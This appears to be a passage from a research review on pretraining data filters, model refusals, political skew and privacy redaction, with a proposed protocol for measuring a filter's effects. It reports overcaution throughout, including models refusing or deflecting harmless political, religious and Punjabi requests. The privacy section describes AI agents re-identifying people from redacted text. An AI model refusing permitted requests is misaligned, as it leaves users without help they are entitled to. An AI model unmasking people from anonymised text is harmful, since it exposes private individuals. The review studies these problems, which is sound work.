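This distinction could matter for unions, because a user might want information about strike law or help coordinating a strike. The experiment was about political activity, though, so it is only indirect evidence about workplace disputes. The American models refused none of the requests set in a foreign democracy, a category whose example cities included Washington and Atlanta. The results therefore give no reason to expect these models to refuse a nurse in Atlanta who wants help with a union vote.

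Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models refused because they misunderstood the requests. They asked the Chinese models, in Chinese, to judge whether each request involved organising people, without acting on it. One model, Doubao, refused some of these classification tasks too. The other three correctly recognised 95.2% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. The Chinese models could tell criticism from organising but often refused to help with either. When asked in English to help with requests that only criticised a government, they refused 41.7% of them.

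The models deflected more often in Chinese, redirecting the user or giving only heavily qualified help in about 23% of their answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. When the researchers counted only explicit refusals, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about other places was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as well widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English. A person who gets only general advice about official channels has not received the help they asked for, so a test limited to explicit refusals would make these models look more willing than they are.

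Broad comparisons between developers are less reliable than comparisons using these matched requests. In a separate test with harmful requests, the difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. With so few models, chance could easily explain a result of that size (p = 0.24), and the excess disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

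In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, answered a survey about abortion in the role of 627 different women. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 17.1% of the women. The rate was 8.1% for White women but 75.0% for women whose race was given as "Other". The survey questions were always the same, so a lack of knowledge about abortion cannot explain the difference. The reasons given for refusing included the topic, answer options that might stigmatise women, and the age of the woman in the role. This was role-play with an older model, so it is weak evidence about how a current chatbot responds to a patient's question.

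The evidence on religion has a similar limitation. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares refusals of requests that name different groups. All the models refused most often when the request named Jews or Muslims, and least often when it named Taoists. Developers may have trained models to be especially careful about groups that are frequent targets of abuse. The result does not show that models avoid ordinary questions about Judaism or Islam.

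Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the request's language as well as its subject. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found that one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates. A shortage of Punjabi text in pretraining could contribute to this, but so could safety training done mostly in other languages.

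### Why these tests cannot isolate a pretraining filter

Models from different developers differ in their pretraining data, post-training and guardrails. A difference in refusals could come from any of these, and most developers do not publish enough information to rule any of them out.

Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content-review system as refusals, along with refusals the model wrote. They offer three explanations for the broad refusals by Chinese models. Companies may prefer to refuse too much because they risk penalties for refusing too little, safety training on other subjects may have spilled over into politics, or the training data may have contained a lot of state media. They say their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The two open models also refused more requests about China, which suggests that the restriction comes partly from the models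 themselves and not only from a provider's guardrail. But this does not show which stage of training is responsible, because pretraining and post-training both shape a model's parameters.

The tests of political even-handedness that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October and November 2025, respectively, examine finished models, so a good result could mean that pretraining was balanced or that post-training corrected an imbalance. Isolating a filter's effect on refusals would require comparing models trained with and without the filter, with identical post-training and no guardrails. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment made this comparison, but it used small models and a filter that targeted the whole subject.

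### The censorship argument

Ball and Hackemann argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, because developers can use these methods to make a model silent on any subject, for any reason. A classifier that removes instructions for building weapons can remove accounts of a massacre if someone trains it on different examples, and making it more accurate helps with both.

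Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese companies also reportedly remove "problematic" information before training. The same government can therefore make a model both ignorant of a subject and unwilling to discuss it. They add that a government could gradually extend laws against harmful content or breaches of privacy into wider restrictions, a concern that applies directly to privacy filters.

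Defenders of privacy filters can reply that such filters differ from censorship in purpose, scope and openness. Ball and Hackemann define misuse as cases that violate internationally recognised human rights, or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. Keeping the nurse's diagnosis out of a model does neither, and privacy is itself a human right. The GDPR protects facts about identifiable people, whereas a ban on criticising a ruling party applies to the whole subject, whoever writes about it. European data protection law is public, and companies and individuals can contest its application in court.

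Purpose is the weakest of these differences, because a user who needs information about strikes is no better off if the developer removed it for a good reason. The difference in scope holds only if filters remove what the law protects and little else. In the Japanese study, about half of the texts flagged by the best fast classifier exposed nobody. The difference in openness is also limited, because the filters are mostly not public, even though the law is. If a developer drops every patients' forum without saying so, outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted to protect the patients or avoid the subject.

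Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger, since governments can ban a model they dislike, and constitutions and courts in democracies limit what a state can demand. They answer that these protections depend on states that are willing and able to enforce them, and that in the US the First Amendment might even protect a company that manipulates its own model. They do not want alignment research to stop. They call for competition between models, better tests for suppressed information, and disclosure of training data and policies, at least to independent auditors.

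Disclosure is especially important for pretraining filters because their effects are hard to notice. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone can find and count deleted posts on a social network, but only the user who receives a chatbot's refusal sees it. If a filter removed the relevant text before training, even that user may notice nothing unusual, because the chatbot still answers.

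## How to measure the skew a filter causes

Suppose a developer removes text that reveals an identifiable person's membership of a trade union. Researchers who want to know how this changes a model would need to take five steps:

1. Label samples of the removed and the kept text, and estimate how much of each group's writing survives.
2. Train models with and without the filter, several times each, along with controls that lose the same amount of text at random.
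3. Repeat the comparison with gentler and stricter versions of the filter.
4. Test knowledge, stance and willingness to discuss, both on unions and on subjects that the filter does not touch.
5. Repeat the tests after post-training and with guardrails switched on.

No published study seems to have taken all five steps for a filter on special category data. Evidence on how to do each step well comes from experiments on other subjects, such as grammar, general facts and politics.

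### Sampling the removed and the kept text

In the earlier example, a filter kept 66,000 of 100,000 documents about unions and removed 34,000. Researchers could draw 1,000 documents from each group and have people label each document's speaker (such as a union member, an employer or a journalist), subject and stance. The labellers should not know which group a document came from.

Suppose the researchers find 182 documents by members in the kept sample and 824 in the removed sample. Because the kept and removed piles differ in size, they have to scale each count up to its full pile before comparing them. This gives about 12,000 documents by members in the kept pile and 28,000 in the removed pile, so the members' retention rate is 12,000 / 40,000, or 30%. Using the sample counts directly would give 182 / 1,006, or 18%.

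The speaker label is the least reliable part of the measurement, because the filter removes the sentences that identify a writer as a member. If labellers miss a third of the members in the kept text but none in the removed text, the estimated retention rate falls from 30% to 22%, which overstates how much the filter removes.

Researchers can avoid this by running the filter on text whose authors are already known to belong to the group. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes such a test for African American language, in which pretraining filters were applied to ordinary web text and to dialogues, hip hop lyrics and social media posts, since a filter may treat the same speakers differently depending on the source. For unions, researchers could use posts contributed by volunteers who have stated their membership in a survey.

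Retention rates and stance labels together give the coverage bias of the text, which is a prediction that the remaining steps can test.

### Training models that differ only in their text

A filtered model has less text to learn from than an unfiltered one, so a fair comparison needs a random-removal control. There are two ways to build one, and each tests something different. The table assumes a full corpus of 100 million documents.

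| Training text | Union documents by members | Union documents by others |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Filtered | 12,000 | 54,000 |
| 34,000 documents removed at random from the whole corpus | 39,986 | 59,980 |
| 34,000 union documents removed at random | 26,400 | 39,600 |

Removing documents at random from the whole corpus takes out only about 34 union documents, so it tests only whether a slightly smaller corpus matters, which it probably doesn't here. Removing documents at random from the union text alone takes out as much union text as the filter does, but leaves the members' share at 40%. If the filtered model does worse than a model trained with this second control, the loss depends on which documents the filter chose. If both models do equally badly, the cause is the smaller amount of union text.

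*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a control of the first kind. It compares removing Persian text about the subjects of certain facts, 8.50% of all Persian tokens, with removing 7.79% at random. The random removal left the evidence for the facts in place, so the drop in recall could be attributed to the missing evidence rather than the smaller corpus.

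The randomly removed documents should also resemble the filtered ones in ways unrelated to the question. For each sentence in its target group, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) picks a control sentence of the same length with a similar average word frequency. But matching too closely would defeat the purpose. For example, a control that removed only first-person accounts would remove members' posts too.

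Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order in which it processes the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, all trained on the same collection of text. Overall accuracy was similar within each size, except in two of the 50 runs. But pairs of runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5. Scores on tests of gender bias varied a lot, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

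The variation can easily exceed the margin of error that studies usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, yet whose scores spread over roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test (plus or minus 3.4 percentage points). A study with one filtered and one unfiltered model cannot separate a filter's effect from such variation unless the effect is very large. Studies can reduce noise with little extra compute by averaging each run's scores over its last few checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) does.

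The random choice of which documents to remove can also affect the results. The effect on general ability may be small, since *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that models trained on five random subsets of the same corpus differed little in accuracy. It could be larger for a subject with few documents, so researchers should make a new random draw for every run.

### Varying the filter's strictness

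If the filter causes a change in the model, a stricter filter should usually cause a larger one. Finding this pattern, called a dose-response relationship, makes other explanations less likely. For stance, however, the dose depends on more than the amount of text removed. The next table extends the example to five settings, using invented removal rates. Members' documents again average +0.5 and the others 0.

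| Setting | Members' documents removed | Others' documents removed | Documents left | Mean stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 0% | 100,000 | 0.20 |
| Gentle | 35% | 5% | 83,000 | 0.16 |
| Standard | 70% | 10% | 66,000 | 0.09 |
| Strict | 95% | 60% | 26,000 | 0.04 |
| Nearly everything about unions | 98% | 98% | 2,000 | 0.20 |

As the filter gets harsher, the amount of text keeps falling, but the mean stance falls and then returns to where it started, because the harshest setting treats both groups alike. Finding no difference in stance between the unfiltered model and the most heavily filtered one therefore doesn't show that moderate filters are harmless. Researchers should plot knowledge against the amount of text left, and stance against the coverage bias calculated from the labelled samples.

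Knowledge may not decline smoothly as a filter gets stricter. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer* found that deleting only the sentences that mention both parts of a fact did not ensure that the fact was absent from the training text. A lenient filter on text about unions might similarly leave enough hints for a model to answer as before, until a stricter setting removes those too.

A filter's effect can also change with scale, as it did when Mohri and colleagues tested quality filters. A dose-response curve from one small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one, and a good study would measure the curve at two or three model sizes.

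### Testing knowledge

Questions should cover facts ranging from common to rare, because a filter can do the most damage to facts the model has only half learned. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) measures rarity by counting how often both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, occur together in the training text. It analyses only facts whose parts occur together at least ten times, because a model has little chance of learning the others. In a Wikipedia corpus, 3,221 of the 7,731 facts in a standard test met this condition.

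Their small model correctly answered all three phrasings of a question for only 20.5% of those facts. When they removed the supporting sentences for the facts it had learned and trained a new model, the figure fell to 17.3%. Most of the questions were no use for detecting the removal because the original model had already got them wrong.

One remedy is to keep only the questions that the unfiltered model answers correctly, but researchers should choose those questions with one set of unfiltered runs and compare the filtered model with another set. The sets should be separate because some correct answers are lucky guesses, and any other model would do worse on those questions, with or without a filter.

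Multiple-choice questions can even make filtering look beneficial. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed text about Warsaw, the model chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic for the first time, because Warsaw no longer competed with it as an answer. Similarly, a filter that removed most mentions of a large union could improve answers about a small one. Open questions are less prone to this problem.

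Some questions should come from people with experience of unions, because exams and encyclopedias rarely cover details such as what happens at a first meeting with a representative.

Every set of union questions needs a matching set on a subject the filter didn't touch. Tenants' associations are a good candidate, because they too have members, dues and disputes. Evaluators should first check the labelled samples to confirm that the filter left text about tenants alone. If the filtered model scores 8 points lower than the unfiltered model on unions and 1 point lower on tenants' associations, the best estimate of the filter's specific effect on union questions is 7 points.

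### Testing stance

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared language models with the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question they read off the probability that a model gives to each answer, which also works for base models. They then calculated

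alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

and averaged it over the questions. The distance is how many steps along the answer scale responses would have to move, on average, for the model's distribution to match the group's.

The measured skew depends on whose opinions the models are compared with. Suppose a survey asks whether unions are good for workers, and people and models answer as follows (the numbers are invented).

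| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Union members | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Unfiltered model | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Filtered model | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The filter lowers the model's alignment with the public only from 0.88 to 0.87, but it lowers alignment with union members from 0.90 to 0.65. The score for the public hardly changes because the unfiltered model was a little more favourable than the public and the filtered one is a little less favourable, so both are about equally far from public opinion. Comparing the two models directly avoids this problem and shows that the answers moved 0.75 steps towards "very bad". Surveys are still useful for judging whether that change is an improvement, though Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against treating it as a benchmark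 to optimise.

OpinionQA covers only the United States, and its multiple-choice format is another weakness. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this format using the 62 statements of the political compass test. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues asked two models for their opinion in ten slightly different wordings. Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. When the models wrote a short text instead of picking an option, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

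The problem persists in newer models. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists recent findings that a model's measured position can also shift with the order of the answer labels and the identity of the user. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) report unexpected shifts in most of the models they tested when they inverted yes-or-no questions. A test on unions should therefore ask both whether employers should have to bargain with a union and whether they should be free to refuse.

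*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the political compass test, a forced-choice test, as consistent and practical on a large scale, and cites evidence that the direction of a model's leaning stays the same across questionnaires. Forced-choice tests are more useful for comparing paired models than for describing a single one, because researchers can give both models identical wording. But a difference that appears in only one format is weak evidence of what users will encounter. The method described earlier, which collects 2,160 answers per statement, varies the wording but still presents models with ready-made statements.

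Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) designed *IssueBench* to resemble ordinary use more closely. They took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations and combined them with 212 political issues. A language model rated each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals. Researchers can add their own issues, such as joining a union.

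Templated prompts can seem unrealistic, however. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked people which prompts a real user would most plausibly have typed. They ranked templated prompts first 25% of the time, compared with 39% for real prompts and 36% for prompts written by a language model. Templated prompts also overstated a model's leaning, most visibly when the supposed user was neutral. Prompts written by a model seem the better choice, but someone who knows unions should check them, because that model may also have been trained on filtered text.

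### Testing willingness to discuss

Researchers usually measure unnecessary refusals with harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest (2023) has 250 handwritten examples, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) considered it too easy for newer models and built *OR-Bench*, which has 80,000 prompts. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones, then kept the rewritten prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe. They added 600 toxic prompts so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

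A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the set of prompts used to test it. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, 4.2% in XSTest and 2.8% in a set based on Wikipedia. The model also refused to answer a message whose writer was simply proud to be Jewish.

Newer sets are often deliberately harder:

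- *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selects prompts close to the point where models begin to refuse, and reports higher refusal rates than on OR-Bench's prompts.
- *ORFuzz* (2025) offers 1,855 cases that ten models refused 63.6% of the time on average.
- FalseReject covers 44 safety categories, and FORTRESS pairs dangerous requests with harmless counterparts, according to *BioTIER* (2026).
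- *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates short, casual questions from Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics.

A hard set is good for finding differences between models, but its refusal rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary users. These sets are also built mainly from categories of harm, so they are a poor source of questions about unions. Researchers would have to write their own, such as "can my boss fire me for talking about a union?" They could pair each one with a question about whether a particular private person belongs to a union, which the model should decline to answer.

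Graders need to score how complete and how slanted a model's answers are, as well as count refusals. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested models on topics that are politically sensitive in China. In one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers' score for following the official line rose to the top of his scale. People should also check some of the scores, because Frank's automated judges reported evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did.

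*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that software that searches for standard phrases such as "I cannot" can miss base models' refusals, because these models do not reliably use such phrases. This method suits comparisons between chatbots better than comparisons between a base model and the chatbot built from it.

### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose an unfiltered chatbot refuses 5% of harmless questions about unions and a filtered one refuses 10%. The number of prompts each model needs is approximately

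n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per model. Telling 5% from 7% would take about 2,200.

The formula assumes independent questions. Ten wordings of 43 questions provide much less information than 430 different questions. Small samples can also be badly misleading, as Frank found when he screened 46 models for political censorship. Effects seemed widespread with eight prompts per condition, but most disappeared when he used 32.

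It also ignores variation between training runs. Suppose the refusal rate of otherwise identical models varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one run of each version and 430 prompts, the power drops from 80% to 32%. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 42%, because they would measure the same two models more precisely without showing how much other runs differ. Five runs of each version bring the power back to just over 80%. Four versions of the training text would then require 20 runs, and varying the filter's strictness would add more, so the full protocol is realistic mainly for small models.

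Researchers should also ask each question several times. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama 3.1 refused to answer in 8.3% to 10.2% of its assigned roles in each of three rounds, but it refused all three times in only 2.7% of them. The overall refusal rate was fairly stable, but the roles in which the model refused changed from round to round.

### Repeating the tests on the finished chatbot

Every version should then go through identical post-training, and the researchers should repeat the tests after each stage. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 this way, using survey questions on sensitive topics such as gender equality in the Middle East and North Africa. The refusal rate rose from 9% after supervised fine-tuning to 19% after preference training and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the accuracy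 of the answers the model did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. The additional refusals were evidently caused by post-training rather than lost knowledge.

When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues also checked the probability it gave to each possible answer. Across all models, these hidden answers matched the survey results slightly better than the answers the models gave openly (0.718 against 0.690). For a union filter, the same check could help distinguish a model that lacks an answer from one that withholds it. The method is reliable only for averages over many questions, and the main result comes from only 29 sensitive questions.

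Post-training also introduces random variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that some measures of bias changed substantially between fine-tuning runs with different seeds, but averaging over the runs usually recovered the underlying pattern.

Researchers should run the same questions with the guardrails on and off, and record empty responses and error messages by subject instead of discarding them as technical faults. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), only 95 of 37,500 queries still ended in errors after repeated attempts, but 71% of those errors concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

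### What outsiders can do

People outside a company can rarely take the first three steps, because the filter and the corpus are secret. But they can run the whole protocol on a public corpus with a filter they build themselves. This would show what such a filter does to models of the size tested. It would show what a company's filter does only if that filter works in a similar way.

Some developers also publish checkpoints, as Ai2 does for OLMo 3. If the base model already knows much less about unions than about tenants' associations, the cause lies in pretraining, but it could be either a filter or the fact that people write less about unions online. If a reluctance to discuss unions appears only after post-training, a pretraining filter did not directly cause it, although the filter may have affected how the model responded to refusal training.

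Data attribution tries to identify which training documents led to an answer. The best-known methods, influence functions, estimate how a prediction would change if a document had counted slightly less in training. Sindlinger and colleagues tested these methods, training a second model without the relevant sentences to confirm that those sentences had mattered. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were relevant. For facts, at most 35% were, and most of the top results for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact.

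Data attribution is of limited use for measuring this skew. It requires the model's parameters and training text, and it can only trace answers to documents in the training set, so it cannot identify those a filter removed. On an open model, researchers might use it to find signs that answers about unions draw mainly on employers' writing, but they would have to confirm this by retraining.

People who can only chat with a model can still compare how well it answers questions about equally rare facts from different sources. Suppose it gives many details that appear only on tenants' forums but almost none that appear only on union members' forums. A filter on union membership could explain this gap, but so could the union forums blocking the company's crawler.

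## Ways to protect individuals while keeping the subject

Removing the nurse's whole post protects her, but it also removes her advice about dues and night shifts. Less drastically, developers can disguise her identity in the text, stop the model from learning certain words, or make up for missing text with other material.

### Redaction and pseudonymisation

*Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP* (Sinha, Saha and Saha, 2025) distinguishes masking identifying details with placeholders from pseudonymisation, which replaces them with realistic substitutes. The table applies both to an invented sentence about the nurse, here called Anna Keller. The last row masks the protected facts instead of her identity.

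| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna Keller, a night nurse with multiple sclerosis at St Mark's in Graz, joined the health workers' union last spring. |
| Identity masked | PERSON_1, a night nurse with multiple sclerosis at ORGANIZATION_1 in LOCATION_1, joined the health workers' union last spring. |
| Pseudonymised | Ruth Berger, a night nurse with multiple sclerosis at City Hospital in Linz, joined the health workers' union last spring. |
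| Protected facts masked | Anna Keller, a night nurse with CONDITION_1 at St Mark's in Graz, joined ORGANIZATION_2 last spring. |

Masking a person's identity leaves in place what the text says about unions or chronic illness. Masking the protected facts instead removes that information and leaves her name, so it is a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to learn about those subjects.

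The pseudonymised sentence reads like ordinary text, but the substitute name may belong to a real person. If a real Ruth Berger works as a nurse in Linz, the model trains on a false statement about her health. Masking has a different drawback, because many tools would also replace the name of the union. Sinha and colleagues report that tools which match phrases against a database of facts tend to mask too much, and that the methods they surveyed had been tested only on English.

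In its guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB suggests replacing direct identifiers with placeholders during training, which it counts as pseudonymisation. This reduces the risk to the nurse, but pseudonymised data are normally still personal data, so the GDPR still applies. Only anonymous text falls outside it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, the chance of identifying someone in anonymous data must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. Data are safely anonymous if they contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person, nobody can link them to other records about that person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual from them. Data that fail any of these tests need further analysis.

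Anonymising text is a form of processing, so if the original contains special category data, the developer needs an exception under Article 9 for the redaction as well. The EDPB presumes that an exception for the earlier processing also covers the redaction if both serve the same purpose, but redaction does not make the original collection lawful if it had no valid ground. If some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the developer handles the parts separately, so a corpus of millions of redacted posts would rarely count as anonymous.

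### Identification from context

The EDPB gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog. The nurse's masked sentence might fit dozens of people, but her full post also mentions a relapse, a refused change of shifts and the length of the dispute, and a colleague could recognise her from those details.

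Software can often identify strangers from anonymised text. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on artificial texts about people with realistic combinations of traits. They counted a person as re-identified if a language model could recover a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough traits to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. The re-identification rate was 44% when the text stated identifiers in their standard form and 69% when it used unusual forms. Most tools failed to reduce the risk from traits that the text only implied. Microsoft's Azure tool reduced the risk most, but it often deleted more than it needed to.

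In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and removed names, handles and personal links. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym.

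In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used interview transcripts based on public information about real people. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts whose subjects AI agents could already identify. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, although several agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also make a training corpus less accurate. If the software changed multiple sclerosis to diabetes, the nurse would be harder to find, but the model would learn something untrue from her account of a relapse.

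These rates are a better guide to the risk of publishing a redacted dataset than of training on one. The attackers had the redacted text, while someone who can only question a trained model must first get it to produce enough of the nurse's details together. All three experiments also used people with distinctive traits or an easily found public profile. However, LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper. If that makes someone in a previously anonymous dataset identifiable, the dataset becomes personal data again.

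### Masking words during training

Token filtering can redact text during training. In the medical experiment described earlier, it harmed performance in the neighbouring field of biology less than document filtering did. A personal-data filter could use the same approach to target only the words that tie the nurse to her illness and her union.

If the developer applies loss masking only to the name, "Anna Keller" stays in the text as context, and the model still trains on predicting "multiple sclerosis" after it, which is the link that the filter should break. The developer would have to mask the illness and the union as well, and lose some of the subject, or replace the name with a placeholder. None of the token filtering experiments described here tested this on facts about people.

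Loss masking is also hard to reconcile with the EDPB's requirement to delete special category data from the dataset, because the original words remain there. Also replacing the name in the stored text fits that requirement better.

### How one person's data affects another's

Detectors miss some personal details, and people ask for deletion at different times, so a corpus nearly always contains some people's data and not others'. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that what a model reveals about one person can depend on its training data about other people.

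In their main experiments, they inserted email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia articles, each address only once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL on the result. They also ran experiments with newer models (Llama 3 and Gemma) and with a collection of legal texts. To look for leaks, they gave each model 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and checked whether its continuations contained an address from the training data.

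Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training. Some addresses did not leak from the copy saved just after the model had trained on them, but leaked from a later copy, after training on other text. This "assisted memorisation" accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. It happened mostly because the later text contained the same names as the addresses. When the researchers removed the later passages containing those names and repeated that part of the training, all but 10 of 177 affected addresses stopped leaking. A privacy test run halfway through training can therefore miss addresses that will leak later.

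They then fine-tuned ten separate models on 10% to 100% of the addresses. When the models chose each next token at random from the most likely candidates, the model trained on all the addresses leaked 283 of them, and the one trained on half leaked 57. Addresses in the smallest set also leaked more often when the training set included others, in one case more than seven times as often. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger training set, the smaller set's addresses leaked more often from the model trained on the larger set.

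Removing some addresses also exposed others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that had leaked, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text and repeated the same prompts, and addresses that had not leaked before now did. It took four rounds of deletion before no more appeared, and other prompts might have found further ones. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained without any deletion revealed fewer new addresses than the models retrained after deletion, so chance variation between training runs does not explain the result. The original model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly easily, which suggests that it had almost memorised them.

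These findings are compatible. Training on far fewer addresses led to far fewer leaks overall, but removing some people's data did not protect everyone whose data remained. If the nurse's colleague objects and the developer retrains the model without the colleague's posts, the nurse's details could become easier to extract. This risk is a reason to remove identifying details for everyone before training rather than delete them one request at a time. A developer that honours individual requests, as the EDPB expects, should test the retrained model for new leaks.

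The experiments covered only email addresses and fine-tuning. A model can state that someone belongs to a union in many ways, whereas an email address is a fixed string. Shared names could well have a similar effect on facts like union membership, but the experiments did not test this.

### Detectors and repeated details

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested how often language models reproduce personal details from their pretraining data. They built detectors from search patterns and rules, which run faster than AI detectors, and ran them on the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. They then checked 1,750 detections by hand, including some from an older set of detectors, which gave them 483 genuine details. They prompted the models with up to 80 tokens that preceded each detail in the original document. The last column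 shows how often the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed the detail exactly.

| Type | Detections in the Pile | Estimated genuine | Repeated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with country code | 0.17 million | 0.03 million | 4.9% |

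The model repeated 13.6% of the 483 details. Even the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, repeated 2.7%. An attacker would not usually have the original lead-in, but prompts of only ten tokens still produced partial matches.

Subramani and colleagues urge developers to filter and anonymise pretraining data aggressively. Their figures strongly support masking the flagged strings rather than deleting the documents that contain them. About a million of the strings that their detector flagged as phone numbers were something else. One was 2147483647, a number common in computer code, whose first three digits are also a Dallas area code. Masking a false alarm removes only ten digits, but deleting the whole document could discard a useful text each time.

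Like other search patterns, these detectors would miss the nurse's illness and union membership. The researchers measured only precision, not how many details the detectors missed.

### Giving the remaining text more weight

If a filter has removed too much text by one group, a developer can give the group's remaining text more weight, as survey researchers do. In the earlier union example, giving each remaining member's document a weight of 2.2 and every other document a weight of 0.73 raises the members' share from 18% back to 40%. Weighting can't help if the filter has removed every member's document.

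*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. OpenAI set the filter to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant many false alarms. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced mostly men, and the version trained on filtered data produced men almost exclusively.

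OpenAI found the reason in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might also be biased.

OpenAI explains its repair with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, dogs make up only a third of what remains. Doubling the weight of each dog picture in training restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and calculated

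weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would recognise broad categories rather than learn the filter's rules.

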